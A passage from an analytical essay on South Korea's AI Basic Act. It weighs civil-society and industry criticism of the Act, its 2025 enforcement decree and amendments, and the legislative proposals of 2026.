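The critics wanted developers of general-purpose AI to publish an overview of their training data and explain how they had dealt with copyright and personal information. Without this, the coalition argued, people would not know that a company had used their work or messages, and so could not act. Users of the chatbot Lee Luda learned of the problem partly because it repeated what real people had written. Such use is harder to notice when a model rarely repeats its sources.

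Part of the government agreed. At the Judiciary Committee, Jeong Hyang-mi, the culture ministry's copyright director, asked for a clause requiring disclosure of the training data behind generative AI. The Democratic Party's Kim Hyun called this unacceptable, arguing that the bill already deferred to special provisions in other laws. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, said Han Duck-soo, then acting president, had settled the matter that morning, and suggested that Jeong had bypassed her superiors. In Asia Business Daily's account, neither Kim nor Yoo answered the point about people who cannot find out whether a company has used their work.

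The objection holds against the Act, though Chang and colleagues overstate it when they describe general-purpose AI as free of obligations such as disclosure. Article 32 imposes safety duties on the largest systems, many of which are general-purpose. High-impact operators must also be ready to give an overview of their training data. But neither rule requires a company to publish information that a novelist or a KakaoTalk user could check.

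Article 35 requires operators only to "endeavor" to carry out impact assessments. The coalition wanted assessments to be compulsory, at least for organisations that use high-risk AI. Chang and colleagues also complain that the science ministry ignored an assessment tool that the Human Rights Commission released in May 2024. Jinbonet has an interest in the tool, as its activists took part in the research behind it. But if the ministry did ignore it, that is hard to justify, because a company making a voluntary effort would benefit from a ready-made method.

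### The exemption for defence and national security

Article 4 excludes AI used for defence or national security, as specified by decree. Chang and colleagues call this a "toxic provision" and say the National Intelligence Service, which has a long history of human-rights abuses and political interference, asked for it. The exemption also worried them because it came weeks after martial law, in which the military had played a part.

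Some legislators had the same concern. At the Judiciary Committee on 17 December, Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party said that someone had tracked lawmakers' locations during the martial-law crisis, and asked whether exempt AI could be used for that. He thought leaving the definition to a decree would exclude almost everything. His colleague Lee Geon-tae said the clause seemed to remove half of the law's scope, according to the minutes that 양 cites. A system that was high-impact because it could threaten life or basic rights could escape every duty if an agency used it for security.

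Yoo replied that separate legislation could deal with defence if necessary. Another science ministry official, Kim Kyung-man, correctly said that the EU's Act does not cover national security either. This weakens the critics' case, because they rely on the EU's example for most of their other objections.

Chang and colleagues argued more convincingly that the Act could have covered defence and security AI until the Assembly passed special laws for it. Under the bill, special provisions in other statutes already took precedence, as Kim Hyun had pointed out at the same meeting when opposing the training-data clause. A later defence law could therefore have overridden the Act without an exemption. Instead, the Assembly exempted these systems before writing any other law to cover them.

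## Did the enforcement decree and the amendments meet the criticism?

The decree addressed little of the criticism, and the amendments that followed mainly added support for industry. The decree could not have resolved some of the complaints, because a decree cannot ban something the statute allows or raise the maximum fine. But the Act let the science ministry add fields to the high-impact list, set the computing threshold for safety duties and decide what an impact assessment should cover, so the critics could reasonably expect some changes on those points.

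According to MLex's *Enhance safeguards in AI law decrees, South Korea civil society groups demand* (2025), a group of organisations asked the ministry in April 2025 to widen the high-impact category, add safeguards against AI risks and let people they recommended take part in the drafting. Lee Jae Myung became president in June after promising full support for AI. Jinbonet and four other organisations responded with a joint statement calling for compensation procedures for harm from AI and rules on how public authorities use it, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI policy needs more balance, civil society groups say* (2025).

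Companies were lobbying too, and one of their main worries was the ministry's power to investigate under Article 40. In April the government said it might use the decree to soften that power, as Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported. The ministry published a first draft of the decree in September and opened the formal consultation on 12 November, ten weeks before the Act came into force.

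### The draft of November 2025

The draft added no fields to the ten in the Act, and its criteria for a "significant impact" covered only a few specific cases. Sangeun Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, an article for the business daily Hankyung, gives the example of Hyundai Steel, which had deployed robotic patrol dogs at its Dangjin plant that August. Critics saw the dogs as a way to monitor workers. The dogs would probably fall outside the high-impact category, because the decree and its guidelines generally left out surveillance technology that does not directly harm life or physical safety. This seems inconsistent with the Act's definition, which also covers significant effects on basic rights.

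The same article quotes Oh as director of the Digital Justice Network, so he apparently still led the organisation under its new name. He said that the EU bans facial recognition in public spaces, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, while the Korean Act "includes no prohibitions whatsoever". He is right about the Korean Act, but the EU's ban on facial recognition is narrower than he suggests, since it concerns live identification by police and has exceptions. He was also criticising the Act, not the decree, which could at most have put those uses on the high-impact list.

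The Human Rights Commission proposed this for emotion recognition at work and school. It published its opinion on the draft on 21 December, and eight days later 15 organisations, including the Digital Justice Network, endorsed all eight of its points in *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea’s recommendations*. The Commission wanted operators' duties to protect job applicants, patients and loan applicants. It also objected that the draft let the heads of the intelligence service, the defence ministry and the police designate AI as exempt on security grounds. It wanted the National AI Strategy Committee to deliberate on such exemptions.

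The draft limited the safety duties in Article 32 to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a level that the Commission said no system in Korea had reached. The Commission preferred 10²⁵, the level at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need:

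6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The Commission's threshold would cover that model, and the ministry's would not.

Chang Yeo-kyung complained that the draft listed only some of the rights an operator should consider in an impact assessment, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. In Kim Seong-yi's interview with her, *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026), she said the list left out social rights such as labour and health. An assessment of AI in a call centre could then examine what happens to recordings of staff, but not whether the software forces them to work at a machine's pace. The Commission wanted assessments to check a system's intended purpose, and it wanted operators to repeat them before any significant change in what the system does.

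The science ministry also announced a grace period of at least one year for fines, during which it would help companies comply. The duties applied from 22 January 2026, but a company that ignored them would not be fined before January 2027.

The ministry said that the draft reflected the views of civic groups as well as industry, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. The 15 organisations doubted this, pointing out that the ministry held an explanatory session on 24 December, two days after the consultation closed. They inferred, without direct evidence of what happened there, that the session was mainly for companies.

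The final decree took effect with the Act but did not satisfy the critics. Chang told the Heinrich Böll Foundation in June 2026 that the rules on assessing basic rights did not reflect the Commission's views at all, and that the ministry and its agencies reviewed the assessments internally. Some legislators also still considered the high-impact list too narrow, and by that summer they were proposing to add AI that manages workers.

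### A job applicant rejected after AI screening

Suppose the supermarket chain's scoring program gives an applicant a low mark, and the chain turns her down. Hiring is one of the listed fields, so the program meets the first test for high-impact AI. Whether it meets the second, a significant effect on her rights, depends on how the chain uses it. If the program discards applications before anyone reads them, it probably qualifies. If it only suggests the order in which a manager reads them, the developer could argue that the manager made the decision that mattered. The developer is the first to judge whether the program qualifies, and the Act doesn't entitle the applicant to see its reasoning.

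The chain has no duties as an operator. Sangeun Lee reported that the draft decree and its accompanying notices treat hospitals that diagnose with AI, employers that hire with it and banks that assess loans with it as merely "users". The Act left some room to treat a hospital as an operator, since the hospital offers patients a service that uses AI. That argument is weaker for a supermarket, which offers job applicants no service.

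Chang calls this the Act's biggest problem. In her example, a company such as KT, the telecoms group, adapts a foreign model and sells it to a hospital. KT has duties, but the hospital does not, on the theory that it only used what it bought. EU law, by contrast, also places duties on organisations that use high-risk systems. Chang said the gap affects job applicants too. When someone asked a public institution why it had rejected a candidate, it answered only that it had bought the program from another company, whose system had given the candidate a B.

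The applicant therefore cannot demand an explanation from the supermarket under the Act, and data-protection law helps her only if the decision was fully automated. Chang prefers the EU's later rules for platform workers, which dropped the word "fully" and gave unions and other worker representatives their own right to information.

If the developer never wrote a plan for explaining the program's scores, the applicant can complain to the ministry. But during the grace period, the developer faces no fine even if it disobeys an order to write one. The supermarket has not breached the Act, and her application remains rejected.

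Her question has also come up in party politics. Moon Geun-young, who chairs the Green Party's science and technology committee, published an article in November 2026 headlined "Was AI the reason I was rejected?"

### Industry's case against the same rules

Five days after the Assembly passed the Act, the Korea Internet Corporations Association published a paper on laws that are meant to promote an industry but block it instead. Its best argument is that a company cannot easily tell early in development whether the rules will apply, because the definition of high-impact AI has no specific standards. A start-up might build a program that ranks documents, then find that one customer uses it to sort product reviews and another to sort job applications.

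According to Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*, the association argued that risk assessments and other preparatory steps impose administrative and financial burdens and delay products in a fast-changing market. It thought a complaint alone should not be enough to start an investigation. It also warned that South Korea would fall behind the United States and Japan, which leave more to companies' judgement. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents software companies worldwide, told the ministry in October 2025 that industry feared the operators' duties would hold back innovation and discourage investment. In its December submission, BSA still asked for more detailed guidance so that companies could comply predictably.

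The competitiveness argument is weaker than the one about clarity. The Act also covers foreign companies that serve the Korean market. Korean start-ups face the rules sooner because they usually sell at home first, but the fines are low, and most of the cost of complying comes from working out what the rules require and documenting it. Clearer rules would reduce that cost without removing any duty.

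ITIF also objects to the kind of duty the Act imposes. It argues that the Act's definition of an AI system could cover statistical models in spreadsheets, and that the amount of computation used in training is a poor predictor of risk. It would replace the paperwork in Articles 33 to 35 with measurable outcomes that each ministry sets for its own field, and have the AI safety institute test systems already in use. This might be an improvement for the supermarket's applicants, because a program that marks down women with career breaks could pass a document review and still fail a test on a thousand sample applications.

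Chang responds that regulators need records. During the Lee Luda investigation, she said, the privacy regulator asked the chatbot's developer how many people under 14 were in its data, and the developer replied that it did not know because it kept no such record. Testing the chatbot's replies would not have revealed the number. ITIF is right that documents alone do not prove a system is fair, but an investigator who finds an unfair result still needs them to trace its cause.

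The two sides also explain the ministry's behaviour differently. Chang and her allies consider it too close to industry. Park (2026), in the law-review article *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, attributes the Act's early move towards the EU model partly to the lead regulator's institutional incentives. Both could be true, since a ministry can want wide authority over AI and still be reluctant to use it against the companies it promotes. The title of an opinion piece by Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, suggests that he saw something similar in the September draft.

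### Shared complaints, conflicting remedies

Civil society and industry both found the boundary between operators and users unclear. CCIA (2025), an American trade association for technology companies, told the ministry that the term "AI business operator" was too broad and that the drafts applied it inconsistently. It wanted separate duties for developers, who build systems, and deployers, who integrate them into services. It also wanted "user" to mean the person who ultimately receives the service, not a company that builds AI into its own services.

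Part of this is close to Chang's position. If the ministry adopted CCIA's definition, a hospital that built AI into its care could no longer be classed as just a user. But CCIA wants to limit the developer's responsibility, while the critics want the hospital to be responsible as well as the developer. They would soon disagree over whether the hospital or the developer must explain a result when the hospital does not understand the system and the developer has had no contact with the patient.

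| Issue | Draft decree | Human Rights Commission | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI | No new fields, few criteria | Define the fields and add emotion recognition at work and school | Specific standards (Korea Internet Corporations Association) |
| Duties | Employers, hospitals and banks are users | Protect applicants, patients and borrowers | Separate developers from deployers (CCIA) |
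| Safety threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations | No computing threshold (ITIF) |
| Impact assessment | Covers a limited set of rights | Check purpose, repeat before major changes | Replace with performance requirements (ITIF) |
| Investigations | New exceptions | Delete the exceptions | Limit the data the ministry may request (ITIF) |
| Fines | None for at least a year | Not among its eight points | A grace period (ITIF) |

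The ministry's choices on investigations and fines favoured companies. The Commission objected that the Act did not authorise the decree to create exceptions to investigations. But industry did not get everything. Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reports a call at an Assembly hearing in February 2025 for a grace period of two to three years. ITIF favours higher penalties for systemic or repeated breaches, which the critics could support.

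### The amendments of December 2025

The Assembly amended the Act on 30 December 2025, before it came into force. Changes to the national AI committee and support for specialists took effect in January. The rest needed further rules, and the ministry published a draft revision of the decree on 21 May 2026, to take effect on 21 July.

Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes the draft revision of the enforcement decree. Under the draft, public bodies must give AI products priority when buying goods and services. An industry association confirms which products qualify by checking whether they use AI, not how they affect people. The revision also covers investment in start-ups through a state-backed fund and sets conditions for new AI research institutes.

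Its most social provision is for "AI-vulnerable groups", meaning people who have difficulty using AI products. The government must let them take part in policymaking and may help them pay for AI services. The draft extends the category beyond disabled and older people to job seekers, women who have taken career breaks, farmers, fishers and employees of small firms outside the capital region.

Under the amendment, the state could subsidise a chatbot subscription for the applicant the supermarket rejected, because she is a job seeker, but she still could not find out why a program had scored her badly. The amendment addresses her lack of access to AI, while Oh and his allies are worried about the AI that other people use on her. The participation it promises would partly meet their demand for a voice in policy, if the government acts on that promise.

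### The bills of 2026 and the new coalition

Legislators filed nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. 안 (2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* that by 7 August seven had gone to the Assembly's science committee and two were open for public comment. Two separate proposals followed, both known as an "AI Basic Society Act". Lee Hae-min of the Rebuilding Korea Party proposed a package (이, 2026, *AI 전환 충격 선제 대응한다…이해민, 'AI 기본사회법' 발의*), and Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party proposed a bill (ZDNet Korea).

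| Sponsor | Proposal | Demand it would meet | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon Jong-deok | Count AI that assigns or manages workers as high-impact | A wider high-impact list | Pending, 7 August |
| Kim Hyun | Make operators limit an AI agent's authority in advance and manage its risks | More safeguards, in part | Pending, 7 August |
| Ahn Cheol-soo | Divide labelling duties between developers and service providers | Industry's demand for clearer roles | Pending, 7 August |
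| Kim Woo-young | Exempt minor edits from AI labels | Industry's demand for lighter duties | Pending, 7 August |
| Lee Hae-min | A national strategy, a right to retraining and an AI levy | Action on unemployment | Filed, August |
| Cha Ji-ho | Rights to explanation, objection, review and redress | Rights and remedies | Filed, 2 September |

Jeon's bill only partly addresses the gap that Hyundai Steel's patrol dogs exposed. It covers AI that significantly influences decisions about placing workers, allocating tasks and managing staff, so a robot that only watches people might still fall outside it. The bill also would not make an employer an operator, so a worker moved to the night shift by software would face much the same problem as the rejected applicant.

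Cha's bill comes closest to what Jinbonet and its allies have sought since the airport dispute. People could demand an explanation of an AI judgement and have someone review it, and a dedicated subcommittee could investigate violations and issue corrective orders. The bill would act as a special law on public services and citizens' rights alongside the AI Basic Act. It would clearly apply to the public institution in Chang's story and less clearly to a private supermarket, although it names labour and finance among its fields. Chang argued in January that the AI Basic Act regulates very little and that health, labour and other fields need special laws, so she may well prefer a bill like this to another amendment.

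In late March 2026, the critics formed a broader coalition of environmental, women's and digital-rights groups, known in English as AI Civil Action. Chang told the Heinrich Böll Foundation that it concentrates on the AI Basic Act and on who controls AI policy. An early setback was a special bill on data centres, which the coalition learned of only after the bill had passed the committee stage. The full Assembly approved the bill within days, without consulting the committees responsible for the environment.

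The coalition scheduled a public forum in Seoul for 6 November, and the Digital Justice Network published the programme, with one session on AI's accountability and another on its public role. On the same day, the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework that puts the AI Basic Act at the centre of all future AI legislation. Its vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said that legislators had filed 477 AI bills in the current Assembly, according to the Electronic Times. He wants ministries to follow a common direction when they write or amend their own laws. That could help Cha's bill if the committee accepts a separate law on rights, or hinder it if the committee treats the present Act as the limit.
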